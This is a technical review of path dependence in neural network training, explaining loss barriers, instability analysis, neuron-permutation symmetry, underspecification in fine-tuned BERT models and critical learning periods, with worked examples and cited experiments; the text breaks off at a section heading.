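# Path dependence in neural network training: how training history changes what a model learns

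## What it means for training history to matter, and how it can be tested

Path dependence in neural network training means that a finished model depends on its training history as well as on the final training settings. Two runs can end with the same data, learning rate and regularisation (a penalty that discourages needlessly large or complicated solutions) and still produce different models because something differed earlier in training. This is a practical concern for AI developers. A developer who finds in testing that one model refuses harmful requests would want to know whether a second model, trained to the same specification but with a slightly different history, would refuse them too.

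### How training works

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. Large language models have billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the training program draws a batch of examples, runs the network on them and computes the loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the desired ones. It also computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Then it moves each weight a short distance the other way:

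new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the length of the step. Developers vary it on a schedule, typically raising it over the first steps and lowering it towards the end of the run. The optimizer is the part of the program that turns gradients into steps, and most optimizers use a running average of recent gradients rather than only the latest one.

Chance determines at least two things in training, the initial weights and the order of the examples. The program draws both from a random-number generator, which gives the same draws whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed.

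Language models are trained in several stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as the stage in which a model processes billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the resulting base model by having it imitate chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). In practice, there are more stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, lists three for the base model alone, and the learning rate follows a different schedule in the first than in the later two. For the 32-billion-weight version, the developers ran the middle stage twice, with different data orders, and averaged the resulting weights. The settings in use at the end of training therefore applied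 to only the last part of a long run.

### What has to differ

A training process is path dependent if two runs with the same final settings but different histories end with different learned solutions. The final settings are the data mixture, learning rate, regularisation and other choices that apply at the end of training. The history is everything before those settings applied, including the order of the data, earlier values of the settings and earlier training stages. Hysteresis is the special case in which someone changes a setting and later restores it, but the model does not end up where it would have without the change. *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases*, a 2022 Alignment Forum post, uses "path dependence" more loosely, for any sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training.

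"Different" can mean three things here, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up.

Weights are the most literal level for comparing two networks, and the least informative. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes, because every later sum stays the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey of such redundancies, uses this swap as its first example. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. A large distance between two sets of weights is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a difference that any user could notice.

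A more useful comparison follows the straight line between the two sets of weights and looks for a hump in the loss. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, define the loss barrier between weights θ and θ′ as the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

ℓ(αθ + (1−α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1−α)ℓ(θ′)

where ℓ is the training loss. If the barrier is about zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity, and researchers usually treat them as lying in one valley of the loss. Kwok and colleagues also compute the barrier after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's, which removes humps that come from ordering alone.

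The next level is internal representations, the values that the neurons take when the network processes an input. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how the two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. The score is 1 when the arrangements match apart from rotation and overall scale.

Behaviour is what the network outputs. It is the level that matters to users, but nobody can observe all of it. Tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include, and two models can agree on all of those but differ off-distribution, on inputs unlike the ones in training and testing.

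### An example with one weight

Suppose a network has a single weight w and, for an ordinary input x, outputs w²x. The desired output is x. At x = 1 the squared error is (w² − 1)², which is zero at w = −1 and at w = +1. Now add an early data source that pulls the weight in one direction with strength c:

L(w) = (w² − 1)² + c·w

The slope of this loss is 4w³ − 4w + c. When c is between −8/(3√3) and 8/(3√3), or about −1.54 and 1.54, the loss has two minima, one on each side of zero. Above that range only the negative minimum is left, and below it only the positive one.

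Run A trains with c = +2. Wherever it starts, small gradient steps take w to about −1.19. Run B trains with c = −2 and reaches about +1.19. The developer then drops the early source from both runs, so that c = 0 and the final settings are identical. At w = −1.19 the slope is now −2, so w rises and settles at −1. Run B settles at +1. The loss and its slope are zero at both points, so more training under the final settings changes nothing. The line between them passes through w = 0, where the loss is 1, so the loss barrier is 1.

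The two models give the same outputs on ordinary inputs because w² = 1 in both. They can differ on a new kind of input where the output depends on w itself, for example w·x. If x = 3, the model with w = −1 outputs −3 and the model with w = 1 outputs 3. No number of tests on ordinary inputs could have revealed this difference.

The same loss also shows that training history does not always matter. If w starts at +1 with c = 0, and the developer raises c to 1 and then restores it to 0, w falls to about 0.84 and then returns to +1. If the developer instead raises c to 2 and lets w settle before restoring c, w ends at −1, which is an example of hysteresis. The outcome also depends on how long c stays at 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, w takes about 125 steps to cross zero, and if the developer restores c before then, w returns to +1.

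Real networks have far more room to move, so the picture of a wall between two valleys may mislead. Kwok and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that curved low-loss paths connect most or all minima. But training will not necessarily follow these paths. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers steered a trained network to other solutions of the same small task, then resumed ordinary training for 8,000 steps. The weights moved only a little, the steered properties kept their new values, and the networks did not drift back towards the original.

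Training history does not have a lasting effect in every system, so its influence has to be tested case by case. *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) reports a test on networks that reconstruct flames from laser measurements. Halfway through training, the researchers switched a setting, γ, from a value 100 times too low or too high to one near the optimum. In ensembles of ten networks per condition, the switched networks quickly began to follow the same course as networks trained with the near-optimal value throughout.

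Trained networks can have hidden disagreements much like the one in the one-weight example. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a string of characters, so the models had to learn their own map of where the cities were. The runs differed only in their seeds, and their final losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then trained every model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. The four cities in each training example were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

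Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Neither accuracy on the familiar kind of question nor pretraining loss predicted these differences well. Median accuracy on familiar questions was 0.89, and models that failed on mixed questions did as well there as models that succeeded. Of the 27 runs with the lowest pretraining loss, only 2 were among the 15 that generalised best. The differences came from the models' representations. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy a good model's internal map, their scores on mixed questions rose to 0.28 and 0.27, but training them to copy the good model's outputs left the score at 0.07. Since only seeds differed between runs, the experiment demonstrates that models with equal loss can differ greatly. It does not show whether anyone could produce a chosen difference by planning the training history.

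### Deliberate changes, seeds and hardware

Two finished models can differ because of a deliberate change in training history, the seed or the hardware. Data order can fall under either of the first two. A researcher might move all the harmful text to the start of training as an intervention and measure its average effect, or the seed might happen to put more of that text near the start of a single run. The effect of a seed also can't be neatly separated into the effects of initial weights and data order. Yang and Park recombined the initial weights and data orders of ten runs and found that a run's original score predicted neither how its initial weights would perform with other data orders nor how its data order would perform with other initial weights.

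Hardware can make two training runs differ even when they use the same seed. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine the parts in whatever order they finish. As *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes, two runs from one seed share their initial weights and data order, but these hardware effects can still differ between them.

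Such tiny errors can grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit of the initial weights leads to vastly different final models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes runs of one configuration that differ only in effects of this size but end as meaningfully different models. The effect on average scores can still be small. *GSLM2* (2026), a study of speech models, reports training one model eight times with the seed fixed. For every reported score, the variance among those runs was less than a tenth of the variance among runs with different seeds. These results are compatible because models can disagree on many individual inputs and still get the same number right.

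Engineers can remove this source of difference with some effort. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes custom low-level routines for training a large language model that make the same computation give the same bits, and lists debugging and stability analysis among the benefits. Even without the noise, training remains sensitive to small changes. Kwok and colleagues made training fully deterministic, copied a network early in its run and disturbed as little as one weight in the copy. The two networks ended in different valleys. The same disturbance later in training had much less effect.

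### Where a run keeps its past

An event early in training can influence a later step only through something the training program has stored. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) survey these stores in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*. Three of them exist in almost every run.

| Store | What it holds | How long a trace lasts | How to test its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer state | Running averages of past gradients | Usually tens to hundreds of steps | Set the averages to zero in one of two copies |
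| Data sampler | The order of examples still to come, and any rule that favours some of them | One pass through the data, or as long as the rule applies | Replay the same batches in a different order |
| Weights | The accumulated result of all earlier steps | No fixed limit | Make the other two stores equal and see what difference remains |

If an optimizer multiplies its running average of gradients by β at every step, a past gradient loses half its influence on that average after log 0.5 / log β steps. This is about 7 steps for β = 0.9, 69 for β = 0.99 and 693 for β = 0.999. Optimizer state alone therefore cannot preserve the effect of an early event until the end of a run of hundreds of thousands of steps. But it can affect the updates just after a change of training stage, and those updates change the weights. Some training methods also keep information about the past elsewhere, such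 as in a slowly updated second copy of the network that guides the first.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose a procedure called branch-and-hold to tell the stores apart. The researcher stops a run, saves its complete state and makes two copies, then changes one thing in one copy, such as clearing the optimizer. Both copies receive the same batches for a set number of steps, chosen to suit the lifetime of the store under test, and then continue training to the end. The researcher repeats this with several seeds and averages the differences between paired copies.

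### Checks on a comparison

The paths being compared need equal total training, or a difference in length could explain the result. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, reports hysteresis in direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of post-training that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Pollanen treats DPO's β setting (unrelated to the β above) as the strength of the pressure towards the preferred answers. On one path, the model trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. On the other, it trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 steps at 0.01. On a score that is positive when the model favours correct answers to three logic questions, the first path averaged +0.29 over five seeds and the second −0.12. Pollanen stresses that the second path did worse despite twice the training. But longer preference training may itself weaken other abilities, and the experiment has no path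 of 400 steps at 0.01 to rule that out.

The runs being compared must also have the same total data. If one run gets toxic text early and clean text later, the other must get the same documents in a different order; otherwise the comparison measures the effect of content as well as order. Adding documents to one run also lengthens it. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) kept the length equal by replacing text instead of adding it. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, from the released checkpoint with its optimizer state. They reconstructed the original data order from its seed, replaced 24,081 of about 12.2 million chunks of text with chosen documents, and used the original run for comparison. The inserted documents make up 0.135% of the tokens in the new run, so the contents still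 differ slightly and the design tests the effect of a document, not purely the effect of its timing. Little else differs between the runs apart from small variations in execution.

Even with that much control, comparing the two runs could mislead. Scientific papers that appeared in neither run became more predictable to the new model, by 0.042 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability), because it had trained on similar papers. Training on a paper itself added a further 0.023. Banaei and colleagues could separate the two effects only because they had paired each inserted document with a similar one and chosen by coin flip which to insert.

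The final phase that both runs share must be long enough for temporary effects to fade. In the OLMo experiment, documents inserted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. A measurement soon after the insertion would have suggested a much larger lasting effect. But more training does not always erase what is left. After both models went through the same full post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained.

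*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) used a longer shared phase. Each pair of small image networks started from identical weights and learned handwritten digits in two halves, 0–4 and 5–9, in opposite orders. Mutlu then cleared the optimizer state and trained both networks on the same sequence of batches containing all ten digits. Since the optimizer state and batches were now the same, any remaining difference had to come through the weights. After 50,000 shared steps, average accuracies over five pairs were 98.5% and 98.3%, but the representations had not converged. On a scale where 0 means perfect CKA agreement, the difference was 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 after 50,000. The models disagreed on 2.9% of images. Since each was wrong on only about 1.6%, most of their errors must have been on different images.

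Mutlu does not report how far apart two networks end up when both learn the halves in the same order from different seeds. If that distance is also about 0.19, reversing the order had no more effect than changing the seed would have had. This is a serious possibility, because Kwok and colleagues found that disturbing a single weight early in training can be enough to make a network reach a different solution, and reversing ten epochs of data is a far larger disturbance. To attribute the difference to order, a researcher would need to show that it is larger than the difference between seeds, or that it has the same direction across many seeds.

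The number of seeds limits what such a comparison can establish. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest at least five seeds for small experiments and three for expensive ones, with a confidence interval around the average difference. They set a stricter standard for claiming that history made no difference: the researcher should state beforehand how small an effect would count as negligible, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. Finding no significant difference with three seeds does not meet this standard.

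## Forking a run to find when its outcome becomes fixed

One way to find out when training history stops mattering is to copy a run partway through and let the two copies finish separately. If both end in the same valley of the loss, that valley was already determined when the run was copied; otherwise, the outcome was still open.

### Instability analysis

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, turned this idea into a measurement that they call instability analysis. It has four steps:

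1. Train a network from random initial weights for k steps.
2. Copy it.
3. Train both copies to the end under the same settings, but with a different random order of the training images and different random alterations to them.
4. Average the two finished sets of weights, W₁ and W₂, in varying proportions, and measure the error of each resulting network.

The instability is the barrier between the copies, measured in error instead of loss and against the plain average of the two ends:

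max over α from 0 to 1 of E(αW₁ + (1−α)W₂), minus ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

Here E is the share of images a network misclassifies. Frankle and colleagues tried 30 values of α for each pair and averaged over nine combinations of initial weights and data order. They call a network stable if the barrier is below 2 percentage points, which allows for some noise.

ResNet-20 is a small image classifier with 274,000 weights. Frankle and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When they copied the network at k = 0, before any training, both copies finished with an error of about 8.3%. But a network with the average of their weights did no better than random guessing, which has an error of 90% with ten classes. The barrier was therefore 90 − 8.3, or about 82 percentage points.

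Copying later gave lower barriers, and every network became stable well before the end of training.

| Network | Images | Stable when copied at | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | Step 0 | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet photographs | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs | Epoch 18 | 20% |

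These figures are based on error on test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any copying point tested.

Copies that separate later have less time to drift apart, which could by itself explain why they are more stable. A network copied after its last step, for example, is stable by definition. To test this, Frankle and colleagues repeated the analysis for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, training each copy for the full number of steps whatever the value of k and restarting the learning-rate schedule from the beginning. The instability was indistinguishable from the original result, so the shorter remaining time did not explain the later copies' stability in these two networks.

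Instability analysis tests only the ordinary randomness of training. Both copies see the same images under the same settings, and a change in the data could have a different effect. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, gave two copies of an untrained network different halves of the training images and kept the other random choices the same. With small batches, barriers appeared between the copies for every network except those with a single hidden layer. Lower learning rates and larger batches partly prevented them. Because the copies received different data from the start, the experiment doesn't show how much the data could change later in training without moving a network out of its valley.

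Hepburn and colleagues also found pairs of networks with a fairly small loss barrier, between 0.1 and 1, where accuracy on the line between the networks still fell by up to 15%. So whether two networks count as connected can depend on whether a researcher measures loss or error.

### Disturbing a single weight

An early barrier has two possible explanations. The copies receive different batches at every step after they separate, so thousands of differences could add up. Or the network could be so sensitive early in training that one small difference is enough to cause the barrier.

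The single-weight experiment by Kwok and colleagues tests the second explanation, because the disturbance is the only difference between the copies. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and confirmed that undisturbed copies finished identical.

At the start of training, disturbing the weights by 0.01% of their initial scale produced a large barrier. Disturbing just one weight by the same relative amount did too, although that change is well below the noise from hardware rounding. After 0.5% of training, or about 125 of 25,000 steps, the same disturbances produced much lower barriers. Halfway through, only very large disturbances, about 10% of the initial scale, produced any barrier.

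A simple calculation shows how a tiny difference between the copies can grow. If the loss has curvature h in some direction, one gradient step with learning rate η multiplies a small difference in that direction by (1 − ηh). With η = 0.1 and h = 5, the difference halves at every step. If the loss curves downwards, with h = −1, the factor is 1.1, and 100 steps multiply the difference by almost 14,000. The difference also grows if the loss curves upwards so sharply that ηh exceeds 2. But the calculation assumes constant curvature. In the real runs, neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially, and Kwok and colleagues do not settle what causes the growth.

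A network's stability also depends on the type of disturbance. Kwok and colleagues compared random noise with a disturbance in the direction of one extra training step. Both produced high barriers at the start of training, but later on, networks tolerated random noise better than the other disturbance.

They compared the finished copies by the distance between their weights, the similarity of their representations (using CKA), and the loss barrier before and after reordering neurons. In ResNet-20, larger distances and larger differences in representation correlated with higher barriers, and reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers. In fine-tuned language models, however, distance between the weights had little or no correlation with the barrier, so it would be a poor substitute for measuring the barrier.

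A wide, shallow network was more stable than a narrow, deep one, and a longer warmup also improved stability, but combining the two did not remove the instability at the start of training. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear, because the paper's main text and its appendix give opposite directions for both.

### Changing one row of text in a language model

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, ran a similar experiment on a language model, but disturbed the data instead of the weights. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a transformer with 124 million weights, on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text, with four runs for each of eight seeds. The four runs were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, in three of the runs, they replaced one of the batch's 256 rows with a passage about a real person, a matched passage about an invented one, or random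 characters. The fourth run continued unchanged.

The models learned the passages from this single exposure. Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two prose passages predicted it better than models that had seen the other, by 0.039 nats for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either advantage. This is reasonable evidence that the models forgot the passage about the invented person, because the experiment could have detected a difference as small as 0.025 nats. It is only weak evidence for the real person, because the smallest detectable difference was 0.079 nats, well above the original effect.

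The change had a lasting effect on the weights. At the end of training, the average distance between a changed run and its unchanged twin was 44% of the distance between runs with different seeds, and most of this gap had opened by the middle of training. But the barrier between twins was only 0.15 nats, compared with 4.93 between runs with different seeds. Speck and Shepard conclude that the changed row moved the model within its valley rather than into another.

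That reading is fair, although a barrier of 0.15 is not zero, and there is no standard threshold for barriers measured in nats. The content of the row did not seem to matter either, since random characters moved the weights about as far as fluent prose and the final barriers were similar. The result fits the results from image classifiers, because step 200 is already 2% of the way through training. But Speck and Shepard changed only one row, at one point in training, so their experiment cannot show when a transformer becomes stable.

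### More pretraining can reduce stability

Copies of fine-tuned image classifiers mostly stayed together, as one might expect when fine-tuning starts from weights that have already been through long training. Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from later pretraining checkpoints, disturbances of up to 1% of the initial scale left barriers between copies near zero. Earlier checkpoints were less stable.

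Language models did not follow this pattern consistently. MultiBERT is a set of repeated training runs of BERT, an early transformer language model from Google. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT checkpoints from pretraining steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million on five language tasks. On two of the tasks, the barriers were highest when fine-tuning started from the last checkpoint. They also fine-tuned OLMo 1B checkpoints from 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens on mathematics problems, and again found that longer pretraining could reduce stability.

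The cause may not be specific to language. Among the image transformers that Kwok and colleagues tested, one that had an extra stage of ImageNet training before the experiment had barriers ten times as high as the same model without it. They suggest that long training may fit a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this explanation. They also averaged over only two runs per condition, so the ranking of checkpoints is tentative.

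On QNLI, one of the two tasks, fine-tuning from the last BERT checkpoint gave 91% test accuracy, compared with 89% and 84% from the earlier ones. If the ranking holds, a developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy would also be picking the one from which a small random change during fine-tuning most affects the final model.

### Barriers that come from the order of neurons

A barrier shows that the average of two networks performs badly, but two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons can have one too, as an example with two neurons shows. Let each neuron output its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, and let the network add the two outputs. Network A multiplies x by 1 for its first neuron and by −1 for its second:

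A(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|

Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order, so its input weights are −1 and 1. It also computes |x|. Halfway between A and B, both input weights are zero, and the network outputs zero for every x. If the task is to compute |x|, A and B both have zero error, but there is a barrier between them. Swapping B's neurons makes its weights identical to A's and removes the barrier.

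Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most barriers are of this kind. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) restates the conjecture as the claim that, if networks are sufficiently wide, then with high probability the solutions ordinary training finds have no barriers between them once their neurons are suitably reordered. This seriously challenges any argument that infers path dependence from barriers. If the conjecture holds, the 82-point barrier in ResNet-20 might reflect little more than the order of the neurons.

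*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) gives the conjecture some theoretical support in a simplified setting, where each layer of the network only multiplies by a matrix. With two layers, W₁ and W₂, the network's output depends only on the product W₁W₂. Replacing them with W₁g and g⁻¹W₂ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix g. No continuous path of invertible matrices joins those with a positive determinant to those with a negative one, because the determinant would have to pass through zero, where the matrix is not invertible. But swapping two neurons changes the sign of the determinant, so continuous paths connect all the zero-loss solutions if reordering is allowed. These paths can be curved, so the result is weaker than the conjecture.

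The practical evidence comes from algorithms that search for a good ordering of neurons, matching them by their weights or by their responses to the same inputs. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) presents three such algorithms and reports connecting large ResNets with no barrier. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) adds that the two networks had trained independently on CIFAR-10 and that no low-loss straight line connected them before reordering. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, extends the method to collections of networks, so that averaging their weights gives a working model.

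The GPT-2 runs are another reason for caution. The average barrier between seeds was 4.93 nats, on top of a loss of about 3.2 for each model. Yet CKA scores between seeds were 0.88 to 0.99 in every layer, close to the maximum of 1. When Speck and Shepard compared the same activations neuron by neuron, the similarity was about zero. The models had learned very similar representations but arranged them differently across their neurons. This difference could account for most of the barrier between seeds, although Speck and Shepard did not align the models to test this.

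Reordering neurons does not remove every barrier. *Git Re-Basin* reports failures with narrow networks and concludes that neuron order is only part of the explanation. Neuron order is even less likely to explain barriers between copies of a single network, because their neurons start in the same order. Reordering has often lowered barriers between networks with different initial weights, but Kwok and colleagues found that it did not lower those between the copies in their single-weight experiment. They take this as a sign that the copies had learned different functions. The search algorithms are approximate and may have missed a better ordering, so a direct test of what the models do would be more convincing.

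### Equal scores and different grammar

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, ran such a test by fine-tuning BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model must classify each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small output layer.

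On ordinary test pairs, all the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, which is designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This often works on ordinary pairs, but it fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Always answering "implies" would score 0% on the HANS rows below, and guessing would score 50%.

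| Test | Lowest of 100 models | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, all pairs where word overlap misleads | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Misleading prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Misleading passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Every model failed on the passive sentences in the last row, so runs don't vary equally on everything the training data left out. A developer would find failures that recur in every run by testing any one model. The swapped sentences are more troublesome, because testing one model is little help in predicting how the next will do.

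Test scores also vary by chance because every test has a limited number of examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates how much variation between runs would remain with unlimited test examples, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a task of recognising paraphrases. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but only an estimated 0.21 would remain. Seeds in the top 15% on one set of examples were just 0.09 points better than average on another. For the larger model, the standard deviation was 2.24 points, and an estimated 2.08 would remain. Small gaps between runs on an ordinary test may therefore come only from the choice of test examples, but a range from 0% to 66% is far too large to explain this way.

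A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar test data but behave differently elsewhere. The term is associated with D'Amour and colleagues (2020). *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) cites their work as evidence that models trained on the same task can perform very differently at test time. Path dependence that ordinary tests miss requires underspecification, because training history could not change a model's behaviour if the data and settings allowed only one pattern. But underspecification alone does not explain why a run produces one model rather than another. In the BERT experiment, the cause was some combination of data order and the output layer's initial weights, which McCoy and colleagues did not vary separately.

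### Barriers between models that follow different rules

McCoy and colleagues suggested that their models had settled in different minima of the loss, but they did not look for barriers between them. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for barriers between the same 100 models in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, starting with the five best and the five worst on the HANS word-overlap pairs. Models within each group were well connected, but there were barriers between the groups, which appeared in the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs alone.

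They then grouped all 100 models by barriers alone. For each pair of models, they used the highest barrier on any section of the straight line between them, so that a hump between two dips also counted. The models formed two clusters. The 88 in the larger cluster averaged 30.1% on the word-overlap pairs, and the 12 in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6%. On ordinary pairs, the averages were 84.4% and 83.9%. Juneja and colleagues describe the models in the smaller cluster as treating a sentence much like an unordered bag of words, and those in the larger cluster as sensitive to syntax.

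The larger cluster had not mastered the grammar, since 30% is still below chance. Its models also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11 points, so knowing a model's cluster only narrows down its behaviour.

Neuron order is an unlikely explanation, because when Juneja and colleagues applied the alignment methods from *Git Re-Basin*, the best match they found left every neuron where it was. They also checked whether the models that relied on shortcuts just needed more training. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, models near the boundary between clusters sometimes moved into the larger cluster as fine-tuning continued, while models near the centre of a cluster moved further in. More training under the same settings would therefore not reliably correct a model that started in the wrong cluster.

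The link between barriers and rules is weaker outside MNLI. On the duplicate-question task, the clusters differed by only 1.2 points on the special test with rearranged words, and the ordinary score separated them more cleanly. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, all the substantial barriers involved one model out of 48. That model did better than the others on unfamiliar sentences, but one model is weak evidence. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture and longer pretraining, did much better on the word-overlap pairs after fine-tuning on MNLI. It had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters, so barriers can exist even when models don't divide clearly by the rule they follow.

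Juneja and colleagues also easily found curved paths between the clusters along which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant while the loss on HANS rose and fell. Ordinary training data therefore barely favors one point on such a path over another, even though the models there handle grammar differently.

### Barriers and misleading cues

In the BERT experiments, researchers had to discover which rule each model followed, whereas Lubana and colleagues built the alternative rules into the data. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 pictures, and the box's position indicated the correct class. A network could then classify a picture by the object or by the box's position.

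Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance intact. For example, moving the box at random lowers the performance of a network that relies on the box, but not of one that relies on the object. They found simple curved paths of low loss between these two kinds of network, but no straight ones, even after reordering the neurons.

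They conjecture that, in general, two good networks must respond differently to some change in the input if there is a barrier between them that no reordering or similar symmetry removes. They prove this only for a simplified case with one hidden layer, and otherwise rely on experiments. The conjecture would be hard to refute, because if two networks had a barrier but responded alike in every test, a defender could say that the researchers had not yet tried the right change to the input. In practice, it is better to treat a barrier as a reason to look for a difference in behaviour than as proof of one.

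In these experiments, the effects of earlier training also persisted after the data changed. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on pictures, 60% of which had the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 pictures without it. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning. For the last column, the researchers replaced the object but left the box in place, so high accuracy means that the network still relied on the box.

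| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Object replaced, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

A test on clean pictures would not have shown that some networks still followed the box, because those networks scored slightly higher on it than the one that had stopped.

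In longer experiments, with 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on clean pictures, a large learning rate produced a barrier between the original and fine-tuned networks, and the fine-tuned network no longer depended on the box. Small and medium rates usually produced no barrier, and the dependence remained. The exception was a network whose original training pictures had all contained the box. It had learned nothing else it could use on clean pictures, so it had to change even at a small learning rate.

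The connectivity-based method in the last row of the table deliberately creates a barrier, using a loss with three terms. The first is the ordinary loss on clean pictures. The second pushes the loss on pictures with the box up toward a target of 1 at points on the line between the current weights and the original ones. The third pulls together the network's average representations of each class with and without the box. The method removed most of the dependence on the box in this case, which supports a link between barriers and mechanisms. But Lubana and colleagues found that both added terms were important for the result, and the third directly discourages use of the box, so the success does not come from the barrier alone.

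## Defective or partial data early in training, followed by normal training

A network that trains on poor data first and good data later can end up worse than one trained on good data throughout, even if the good phase is long. A critical learning period is an early stretch of training in which a temporary defect in the data does lasting damage. The idea comes from critical periods in biology. If a kitten grows up with one eye covered, that eye may never see well, while covering it later in life does much less harm.

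### Blurred images

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) simulated a cataract by blurring the images an image classifier saw early in training. For the first t₀ epochs (passes through the training set), they shrank each 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroys fine detail. They then trained the network on the sharp images for another 160 epochs. The control network trained only on sharp images, also for 160 epochs, so every network had the same amount of good data, and the ones that started with blur had more training in total.

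If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network was much worse, with up to three times the control's error. Achille and colleagues also placed a 40-epoch stretch of blur at different points in training to find when the network was most sensitive. The damage peaked at around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising fast. Blur late in training did little or no harm.

Other defects did less harm than blur. Networks that began with upside-down pictures, or with the ten labels shuffled among the classes, quickly recovered once the data were normal. Replacing every picture with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blur did, even though a blurred picture still contains some information about its subject and noise contains none. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred pictures learns, falsely, that pictures have no fine structure. The first-layer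 filters support this, because they came to respond to fine detail in normal networks but never did in networks whose blur ended too late.

An upside-down picture has the same kinds of edges and textures as an upright one, so the early layers can stay as they are. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models, also interprets the contrast to mean that what a system learns early is hardest to change in its low-level representations.

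### The learning rate when the defect ends

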